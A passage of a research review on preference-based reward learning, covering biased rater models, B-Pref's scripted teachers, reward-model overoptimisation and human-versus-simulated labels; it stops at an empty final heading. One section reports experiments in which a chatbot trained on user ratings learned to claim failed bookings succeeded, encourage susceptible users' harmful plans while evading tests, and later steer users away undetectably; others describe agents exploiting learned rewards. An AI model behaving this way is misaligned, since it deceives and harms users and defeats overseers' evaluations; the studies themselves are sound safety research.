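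In one of their examples, a driver has to merge into traffic. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way however much they value speed, so the learner can infer almost nothing about that value from their driving. Drivers who plan three steps ahead leave the road to overtake if they value speed enough, and merge otherwise. With four possible reward functions, a guess gives the true one a probability of 25%. The geometric mean of the learner's probability for the true one stayed at 25% after it watched drivers who plan seven steps ahead, and rose to 50% after it watched those who plan three. Noise in comparisons helps the learner for a similar reason.

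The benefit disappears if the learner's user model leaves out the bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with the standard assumption of a noisy-rational user, who takes better actions with higher probability but has no systematic bias. The results were often worse than if the learner had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one gridworld, a short-sighted user walked to a nearby reward because a better one was beyond their planning horizon. The learner inferred that the nearby reward was worth about as much as the better one, or more. The wrong assumption made much more difference to the results than the kind of irrationality did.

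A roughly correct model was often enough. Learners that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually beat those that assumed noisy rationality, as did learners that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. This fits Hong and colleagues' bound, which guarantees small reward errors only for small model errors, since treating a strongly short-sighted person as noisy-rational is a large model error.

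Chan and colleagues simulated all the users in these experiments because they couldn't assign biases to real people. A simulation that uses the same choice rule to generate answers and to interpret them doesn't measure the loss from assuming the wrong rule, which was the largest loss they found.

### Judging a segment by more than its summed reward

The Bradley–Terry rule says how a difference in score turns into a choice, but leaves open what people score. Most methods assume that it is the sum of the rewards within the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how far a segment departs from the best possible behaviour. They use regret for a single segment, measured from the state in which it starts:

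$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{summed reward} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

$V^*$ is the most reward that anyone could still earn from a given state. (This version applies when actions have no random effects.)

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and two segments start five steps from that goal. In the first, the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the standard account predicts a 50–50 choice. The first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. At $\beta = 1$, the regret account predicts that people prefer the first 98% of the time, which seems closer to what most people would do.

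Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited answers based on regret, a learner that knows the rule can recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Answers based on summed reward don't always guarantee this, for example when the user makes no errors or the segments are one step long. In preferences they collected from people in a grid world, regret predicted the answers better than summed reward and led to better policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds a third candidate, the change in expected return over a segment, and reports that it also fits human data better than summed reward.

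The regret account has weak points too. It assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible outside their expertise. It also assumes that they prefer a good decision to a bad one that happened to turn out well, so they would judge a lottery ticket a bad purchase even if it won.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on summed reward work as well as they do, even if people judge by regret. When such a method is applied to regret-based answers, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is the change in expected total reward from taking an action instead of the best one. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, and all worse actions have negative values. An agent that treats these values as rewards therefore does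 best by taking the best action every time, which is also what the user wants.

The explanation depends on the zeros being exact. If the learned function gives +0.1 instead of 0 to an action on a path that returns to its starting point, the agent can gain by repeating that path forever.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar account of choice. In their model, people score a segment by its summed reward plus $V^*$ of the state where it ends. If two segments start in the same state and nothing random happens, this account predicts the same choices as the regret account, because $V^*$ of the shared starting state cancels out. Their conclusion differs because their learner assigns a reward to each state rather than to each action. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps from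 the same state, such a learner learns $V^*$ itself as the reward. The agent is then rewarded for being in a state with high $V^*$, and can collect that reward by staying there.

In a 2018 experiment, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely.

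### From reward error to regret

Even a small error in the reward can cause a large regret. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state task. A waiting state gives 0 points, a preparatory step gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the waiting state. Suppose the goal gives 20 points and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds 1% of the time. The best policy repeats this cycle and earns an average of 0.19 points per step.

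Suppose the learned reward function is correct for the waiting state and the goal but gives the preparatory step +1 instead of −1. Under this function, going round earns 0.21 points per step, while staying at the preparatory step earns 1. The optimised agent therefore stays there, and the user gets −1 on every step, the worst possible result in this task.

The learned reward function would score very well on an ordinary test. If the test data come from the best policy, the preparatory step makes up about 1% of them, and the average error is 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 20. This average weights each error by how often its state appears in the data, but the optimised agent spends all its time in the one state where the learned reward is wrong.

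The same task illustrates Fluri and colleagues' finding that no fixed level of average error is safe for every dataset. With the test data just described, any average error below 0.01 leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the preparatory step made up only 0.1% of the data, the same mistake would produce an average error of only 0.002 and still lead to the same worst result.

For a related reason, Hong and colleagues bound the error in the learned reward parameters but not how badly a policy trained on that reward will perform. A new environment can amplify a small disagreement between the learned and true rewards, so they see no way to bound performance without knowing where the system will run.

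*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that a system can have high regret and still leave people better off than they would be without it. The paper proposes comparing the system's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. In the three-state task, this baseline is 0 if the world stays in the waiting state without an agent. A policy that earns 0.05 per step has regret but helps, while the one that stays at the preparatory step does harm.

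### Whether real raters meet the conditions

These proofs show how wrong a learner can be if the user behaves in a certain way. They can't show that real raters behave that way, and preference data often can't settle it either. The bound of Hong and colleagues depends on the model error at the person's true reward parameters, and accurate predictions of new answers don't show that this error is small. In the one-feature example, the learner with the wrong $\beta$ predicts exactly the right 80%, because its inflated weight offsets the wrong $\beta$.

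In an everyday example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, either because she enjoys them more or because she wants to be healthy. User models based on these two motives predict this choice equally well. Their predictions differ only when she is offered a healthy ice cream, so an assistant can't learn which model is right from a dataset without such an option.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by giving people a task with known rewards. Knox and colleagues did this in their grid world, which let them compare each account's predictions with people's actual answers. The result applies to people who have learned that task and may not carry over to raters who judge by their own values. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. If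 so, a proof's conditions could hold for a rater in one study but not in another.

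## Experiments in which a program plays the user from start to finish

Many tests of preference-learning methods involve no people. In a closed design, one hidden reward function, such as the scoring rule of a simulated walking task, supplies both the labels and the final grade.

Failures are easy to trace when a program plays the user throughout. If an oracle teacher answers every question correctly and the policy still earns far less than one trained on the true reward, the cause must be the method or the number of questions. But the experimenter must decide in advance how the simulated user will differ from a perfect judge, and the results cover only those differences.

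### Six scripted teachers

Early closed experiments used oracle teachers, which Lee and colleagues considered unrealistic. For B-Pref they wrote a program called SimTeacher that can give imperfect answers in several ways. It handles a pair of segments as follows:

1. It adds up the true rewards in each segment. If both totals are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the question, like a person who sees nothing worth comparing.
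2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it answers "equal", which the learner records as half a vote for each segment.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random from the Bradley–Terry rule, in a version that can give later steps more weight.
4. With probability $\varepsilon$, it reverses the preference it has just drawn.

The formula in step 3 is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^1\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^0\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^1\right)}$$

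where $H$ is the number of steps in a segment and $r_t^i$ is the reward at step $t$ of segment $i$. The constant $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted. At $\gamma = 1$ every step counts equally, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ each step counts 10% less than the one after it. The walking tasks in B-Pref use segments of 50 steps, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

The benchmark has six teachers. One is the oracle, and the other five each change one setting. To see how they differ, suppose a walking robot earns rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in clip A, for a total of 2.0, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 in clip B, for a total of 1.8. Suppose also that any teacher with a threshold uses 0.22.

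| Teacher | Settings | Answer for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | A |
| Stoc (stochastic) | β = 1 | A with probability 55% |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 90% |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | A |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | "equal" |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |

Myopic chooses B, with a weighted total of 1.63 against 1.58 for A, because the robot does better towards the end of B. Skip gives the same answer as the oracle because both totals are well above Skip's threshold.

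Reward scales differ between tasks, so Lee and colleagues set each threshold to a tenth of what the robot's current policy earns on average over a segment of that length. (The 0.22 in the example fits a policy that averages 0.55 per step.) Skip therefore discards a pair only when both clips earn far less than the current policy's average.

They did not adjust Stoc in this way, so its reliability depends on the scale of a task's rewards. If every reward in the example were ten times as large, Stoc would choose A 88% of the time instead of 55%. Stoc also errs mostly on pairs with similar rewards, while Mistake errs equally often on all pairs.

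Giving each teacher only one fault lets an experimenter measure that fault's effect. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single teacher resembles a real person, but point out that other researchers can combine the faults.

### Which faults did damage in 2021

In two of the benchmark's four tasks, a simulated robot learns to walk on two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped). In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a target.

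Lee and colleagues compared two methods that were prominent at the time. PrefPPO is their update of Christiano and colleagues' loop, using a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm. PEBBLE, from 2021, first lets the robot explore without feedback so that its early clips show varied behaviour. It also stores all past experience and rescores it whenever the reward function changes. Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same exploration phase to make the comparison fair. Neither method had information about the teacher's fault.

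They ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the results to limit the influence of unusually good or bad runs. PEBBLE did better in most cases, with the largest gains on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, which never give a wrong preference, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, even though Mistake reverses only one answer in ten.

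On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, Skip and Equal led to better policies than the oracle did. A likely reason is that an answer of "equal" shows the learner that the two options are close, which the oracle's answers never do. This is a reason to offer human raters an "equal" button, though the result alone doesn't show that people would press it at the right moments.

The closed design also made it easy to compare ways of choosing questions. On Quadruped, PEBBLE learned best from pairs whose outcome was hard for its reward function to predict. Choosing pairs to cover a wide range of behaviour was no better than choosing at random. The hard-to-predict pairs drew more "equal" answers from the Equal teacher but still led to higher returns. This advantage could shrink with people, because a pair that is hard for the reward function to predict may also be hard for a person to judge, and people,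 unlike the Equal teacher, can get tired of close calls or answer them carelessly.

Christiano and colleagues proposed handling wrong labels by allowing for random answers. Lee and colleagues tried this with the Mistake teacher on Walker, and the gain was marginal.

### The same teachers in later work

The teachers are now a standard way to test whether a method can cope with unreliable users. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used the Mistake teacher because it had been so damaging, and raised the teacher's error rate to as much as 30%. The paper's method, also called RIME, looks for labels that conflict with the current reward function. It leaves doubtful labels out of training and reverses any label to which the reward function gives a probability below one in a thousand.

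In the button-pressing task, PEBBLE succeeded in 93% of trials when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers. When the teacher reversed 30%, PEBBLE succeeded in only 22%, despite having twice as many labels. RIME's success rates under the same conditions were 99.9% and 80%. RIME was built to remove random reversals and should do well against a teacher that makes them, so the tests with other teachers are more informative. RIME had the best average over the Oracle, Skip, Equal and Myopic teachers in all four tasks that Cheng and colleagues tried, though in some tasks its lead was small compared with the variation between runs.

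The choice of teacher could reverse the ranking of methods. In a hammering task, MRN, a method designed to need few labels, succeeded in 67% of trials with the oracle, against 37% for PEBBLE. With the Mistake teacher, averaged over five error rates, MRN succeeded in 6% and PEBBLE in 26%. Results varied widely between runs, but some of the other label-saving methods also matched or beat PEBBLE when errors were rare and fell behind as errors became common. A researcher who wants to know which method will suit real users therefore has to know how those users err before choosing the simulated teacher.

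Other forms of feedback also require changes to the simulated teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 users who label single segments as good or bad. Each user has a weight for each of three features, such as stable posture or keeping to a target speed. A user without faults calls a segment good if its weighted score, which lies between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.5.

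Kim and colleagues rewrote B-Pref's five faults for this setting. For every label, the program picks one of the five at random and applies it:

| Fault | Form for good/bad labels | Milder level | Stronger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Says "good" with a probability that rises with the score | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.85 |
| Mistake | Reverses the label | 10% of the time | 20% of the time |
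| Skip | Leaves out the label at random | 10% of the time | 25% of the time |
| Equal | Gives a label of one half near the cut-off | within 0.1 | within 0.2 |

The milder level altered 16% of labels and the stronger one 28%.

Some of the faults changed when they were adapted. Skip originally discarded pairs of poor clips, but here it removes labels regardless of quality. The stochastic fault became much more severe because a score can exceed the cut-off by at most 0.5. At $\beta = 1$, even a perfect segment gets the label "good" with a probability of only $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, about 62%. This fault applies to a fifth of the labels and reverses between 38% and 50% of those, so it accounts for roughly half of all the labels altered at the milder level. In B-Pref, a teacher with the same $\beta$ answers almost perfectly when two segments' totals are five points apart, so two studies can report the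 same $\beta$ for very different users.

Kim and colleagues tested a method that sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each. With three or five groups and error-free labels, it satisfied the simulated users better than one policy for everybody or a separate policy for each person. This largely held at both noise levels. The researchers measured satisfaction with the same weights and features that produced the labels, and left tests with real people and physical robots to later work.

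### Why a high learned score can mislead

A learned reward function contains errors even if every label is right, and the policy trains on this function rather than the teacher's own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model optimises harder against such a function. The experiment would have needed a huge number of labels from people, so they used a large trained scoring model, which they call the gold model, in place of human raters. It has 6 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons during the work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

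The experiment has four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the program labels the one with the higher score as preferred. The gold model is therefore an oracle teacher. It produced 100,000 comparisons, of which a tenth served only for testing.
3. A smaller scoring model, the proxy, learns from these labels. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
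4. The language model optimises its answers against the proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, while the experimenters track the gold model's score.

They measure how far optimisation has moved the language model by the KL divergence between its new and original distributions of answers, and write $d$ for the square root of that divergence. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. If the original model's average gold score is set to zero, the gold score follows these curves:

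$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both curves, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain in the score and $\beta$ describes the effect that later lowers it. The values of both constants differ between the two curves and depend on the proxy's size and training data. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the rationality constant.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150, and falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the distance of its peak. Beyond that point, the gold model scores the optimised answers lower than the original model's.

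The proxy's score keeps rising, so an experimenter who sees only that score has no sign that anything is wrong. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. That is better evidence for the curve than a fit to existing data.

Part of the explanation is statistical. Suppose each answer's proxy score is its gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer picked at random has an average error of 0. The best of 1,000 by proxy score has an average proxy score of about 4.6, made up of 2.3 points of real quality and 2.3 points of error, because choosing the highest proxy score favours answers with large positive errors as well as good answers.

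In general, the share of the gain that is real equals

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

This share is never negative, so errors of this kind can make optimisation less effective but can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, because the proxy's rules of thumb stop working for such answers. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

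A rare fault is enough to produce a peak. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad but contains something that makes its proxy score higher than that of any normal answer. The highest-scoring of 10 answers will be one of these 0.1% of the time, the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 10% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 60,000 over 99% of the time. A test of the proxy on 1,000 randomly sampled answers would probably include none of them.

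Larger proxies and those trained on more data were less prone to over-optimisation, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Penalising the model for moving away from its original answers, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

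Gao and colleagues also used the curves to calculate the benefit of collecting new labels during training, but did not test it. If the constants stay the same, splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new proxy, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. This fits the earlier finding by Christiano and colleagues that fresh comparisons keep a policy from exploiting the reward function.

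*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate proxy to exploit. It replaces the gold score with win rates judged by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The curve found for reinforcement learning still fitted the results, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers can't be the whole cause.

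*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It proposes that performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use. While $K$ is the limiting term, moving further from the original model helps. Once $\log M$ is the limiting term, only more comparisons help, and they help slowly: ten times as many, from 10,000 to 100,000, raises the limit by about 12%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. It levels off instead of turning down, because the paper derives it as an upper limit that a suitable procedure can reach.

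All the gold-model results treat the gold model's scores as the truth. A person can prefer an answer that only looks right, as when a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. These experiments can't reproduce that error, because whatever the gold model prefers is right by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They add that scoring models may resemble each other, in which case a proxy would share some of the gold model's mistakes and the measured over-optimisation would be too small. AlpacaFarm also found a rise and fall with human labels and human graders, so the general pattern doesn't depend on gold models alone.

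### Models that learn to exploit simulated users

In the gold-model experiments, the language model can exploit errors in a score but has no information about the user. A chatbot that learns from its own users' ratings can also adapt to the person it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. The same model, or GPT-4o-mini in one setting, played the users and rated the replies.

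In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users, a program collected the best- and worst-rated conversations, and a learning algorithm made replies like those in the best conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst less likely. The settings were therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

In the booking setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when the chatbot reports the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In the therapy setting, users wanted approval for harmful plans such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared with Google's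 Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

These results come from experiments in which all users reward harmful replies, which is unlikely in a therapy-like conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. In the first version, the descriptions implied that these users were gullible, which made them easy to recognise, but the result held with other cues.

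Such behaviour is hard to find by ordinary testing. When 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations would include none of them 36% of the time. The chatbot trained with this share of susceptible users scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harm. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead steered users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

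The experiment could reveal the harm because a separate language model, as well as the simulated users, graded the chatbot's replies. It checked them for lying, encouragement of harmful plans and similar faults. Without this check, the experimenters would have seen only the simulated users' rising satisfaction, and the training would have looked like a success.

The experimenters wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so it is not surprising that the chatbot learned it. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic, and they ran no tests with real users, partly for ethical reasons. Their argument depends only on a small minority of real users sometimes rewarding harmful replies, which seems plausible. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback misled human annotators on factual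 and coding questions. The simulation is good evidence that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a weakness that some users have, but it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are or how quickly a deployed chatbot would find them.

### Faults that nobody wrote in

Closed experiments are most useful for testing the method itself. If a learner can't recover a known reward function from an oracle's answers, it probably has a bug or needs more questions, and the experimenter can plot the learned rewards against the true ones to see where they differ. Lee and colleagues made this comparison for all four B-Pref tasks and found that the rewards matched reasonably well.

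Ablations, which remove one component of a method at a time, also need far more answers than people could practically give. Cheng and colleagues used 80,000 labels for each run of the hammering task at the highest error rate, which would take a person 89 hours at four seconds per pair. Scripted teachers let them test RIME's components separately. One test showed that, at a 30% error rate, success on the button-pressing task fell from 80% to 51% when the method ignored suspicious labels without reversing any.

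Robustness is harder to interpret, because an experiment tests only the faults that the experimenter included. Random reversals are an especially mild fault in one respect, because collecting more answers cancels them out. If the Mistake teacher answers the same question five times and the learner takes the majority, the error rate drops from 10% to 0.9%. But a person who always overrates fast-looking movement would give the same wrong answer all five times. Among B-Pref's teachers, only Myopic has a consistent bias of this sort.

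The six teachers also share assumptions that comparing them cannot test. They all judge a segment by the rewards inside it, so none can represent a person who judges by regret, as in Knox and colleagues' account. They keep the same reward function throughout the experiment and answer each question independently of earlier ones, whereas people may change their standards as they see more clips. A method could do well with all six teachers and still fail with a person for any of these reasons.

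A small test with people in the *RIME* study suggests that real errors can be quite different from simulated ones. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. The students' error rate, measured against a reward function written by experts, reached nearly 40%. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of their labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, as it had with the Mistake teacher.

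If the students had reversed their answers at random 40% of the time, each label would have carried at most 0.03 bits of information about the experts' preferences. A hundred labels would have carried about as much information as three error-free answers, which seems far too little to teach a backflip. The students' disagreements with the formula were therefore probably not random. The students may have disagreed with it mostly on pairs that were nearly equal, where a wrong answer does little harm, or they may have valued something in a backflip that the formula left out. A Mistake teacher with a 40% error rate would disagree with the formula as often as the students did, but it would not represent either possibility. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated noise that is closer to how people make mistakes.

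## People and scripted teachers judging the same behaviour

The five students in the *RIME* study disagreed with an expert formula on nearly 40% of pairs and still taught a robot to do backflips. A scripted teacher that often disagrees with people might therefore be a usable replacement for them. To test this, researchers could run the same learning method once with people answering the questions and once with a scripted teacher, then compare both the answers and the trained policies.

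### The first comparisons, on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues compared people with an oracle teacher in 2017. People answered 700 questions on each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 on each of seven Atari games. The oracle answered questions on the same tasks, and the researchers graded the resulting policies by each task's own score. On the robot tasks, people's labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. On most of the games, people's labels did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels.

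People's labels worked better than the oracle's on Ant, where a four-legged robot has to move to the right. The instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped the robot learn more than the small bonus for staying upright in the task's own formula did. People's labels also worked well on Enduro, a racing game about overtaking other cars. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes anything, so it learns little from the score. The raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which is an example of reward shaping, or giving credit for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself.

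In Q\*bert, a game about changing the colour of blocks, the policy trained on people's labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. They suggest that people's labels worked slightly less well than the scripted teacher's elsewhere because raters made mistakes, contractors on the same run judged differently, and uneven labelling rates concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

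The experiment made it easy for people to agree with the formula. The robot tasks normally penalise large torques at the joints, which nobody can see in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty. Their instructions to raters were also close to a scoring rule. For the one-legged Hopper, for example, raters had to favour movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. The results therefore measure how well people apply a written rule more than how well a formula captures what they want. The human results also come from only one run per task, while the oracle results are averages of three or five runs.

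*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports less favourable results for human labels. The agents first imitated an expert player and then learned from comparisons. The full schedule had 6,800 labels per game, about nine hours of work for a person. People's labels gave a better result than the oracle's on only one of the nine games, BeamRider. Their results were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and similar on most of the others.

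Ibarz and colleagues tried to find the cause. A policy trained on oracle labels can fail because the learned reward function doesn't fit the labels or because the agent doesn't manage to maximise it. With people there are two more possibilities, which are that they make mistakes and that they want something other than a high score. When Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned rewards against the game score, the reward functions trained by the oracle tracked the score reasonably well in most games. Those trained by people did not in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. (The plots flatter the oracle somewhat, because they show its most successful run, while there was only one human run to show.)

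To separate the effects of raters' mistakes from those of different goals, they made the oracle give wrong answers at various rates. They estimated the raters' mistake rate at 5% to 10%. Errors at that rate made little difference to the oracle's results in most games but made them much worse in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes can therefore explain part of the failure in that game, but not the failures in Breakout and Pong.

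In those two games, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent could therefore gain by dropping the ball, since the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters penalised deaths, which the game score ignores, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips where it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

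Raters shaped the reward in these games, as they had in Enduro, by giving credit for steps towards scoring. Credit for getting closer to another car leads the agent to overtake it, which the game rewards. Credit for hitting a ball does harm if the agent can collect it repeatedly without scoring. Shaping can therefore help in one task and ruin another, and it doesn't occur when a scripted teacher applies the game score.

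Agents trained on people's labels may also have done worse partly because the labels arrived less often. The oracle labelled new clips every 100,000 training steps, while people's labels arrived about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. This gave the agents trained by people more time to exploit an outdated reward function before new labels could correct it.

### Fifty people for each pair

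In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested the oracle teacher itself, using three tasks for a simulated two-legged robot: standing, walking and running. For each task, they trained one policy on people's labels, one on oracle labels and, as a reference, one directly on the task's reward.

Each policy trained for 500,000 steps. The first labels came after 10,000 steps of exploration, and further rounds followed every 20,000 steps, making ten rounds in all, the last at step 190,000. A round with people worked as follows:

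1. The program picked 200 pairs of segments on which several copies of the reward function disagreed.
2. Fifty people judged each pair. They could choose either segment, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't tell.
3. The most common answer became the label. If that answer was "cannot tell", the program discarded the pair, which happened to at most 27 pairs in a round.
4. The reward function trained on 100 of the remaining pairs, drawn at random.

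In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

The first round allows the cleanest comparison because the policies had not yet received any information about their tasks and were identical, so the crowd judged the same 200 pairs once for each of the three tasks. The majority label matched the oracle's on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Metcalf and colleagues then trained policies on these labels alone for another 20,000 steps.

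The table gives the normalised returns, calculated step by step against the reference policy, for this test and for the full ten-round training.

| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test after one round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
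| Full training, after the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round, people's labels worked better than the oracle's on all three tasks. Over the first 190,000 steps of full training, the two worked almost equally well. After that, the oracle's labels worked better on every task, and much better on the standing task.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. The oracle labels two segments equal only if their total rewards are exactly the same, which never happened in the first round. The crowd labelled some pairs equal, and its votes were split on most of the others. Early in training, the robot mostly flails, so many pairs are about equally bad. A tie gives the learner this information, which is probably also why B-Pref's Equal teacher beat the oracle on one task. Metcalf and colleagues didn't test this explanation,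 although they could have done so with little extra work by adding a threshold for ties to their oracle.

Ties also lower the agreement figures. If the crowd calls 15 of 100 pairs equal, an oracle that never calls ties can match it on at most 85. But ties were about equally common in all three tasks, so they don't explain why agreement was so much lower for running.

People agreed with each other more later in training. The crowd's Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Despite this, policies trained on people's labels fell behind those trained on scripted teachers' labels later in training.

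The paper takes the late gap as a sign that people struggle to judge behaviour once it is close to the target, and the rising agreement as a sign that judging gets easier. These interpretations are hard to reconcile, but both observations would make sense if people increasingly agreed on something that the formula doesn't reward. The walking task offers some support for this explanation, because the policy that people trained to walk was actually running, with both feet off the ground at once. The walking instructions came from Christiano and colleagues, who had told raters to favour movement to the right and then height, which doesn't discourage running.

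Metcalf and colleagues also tried to improve the labels by keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most. They trained new policies on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement and on the 100 with the lowest.

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the high-agreement pairs gave worse results than training on a random selection for standing, and much worse results for walking. For running, the results were slightly better, but the difference was within the variation between runs. This is probably because people agree most on easy pairs, and easy pairs alone do little to teach a learner finer distinctions. Discarding contested pairs is a common way to clean a dataset, but here it would have removed useful information. However, the test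 could show only a limited difference, because 173 pairs were left after the discards and the hundred with the highest agreement therefore shared 27 pairs with the hundred with the lowest.

### What the crowd study can support

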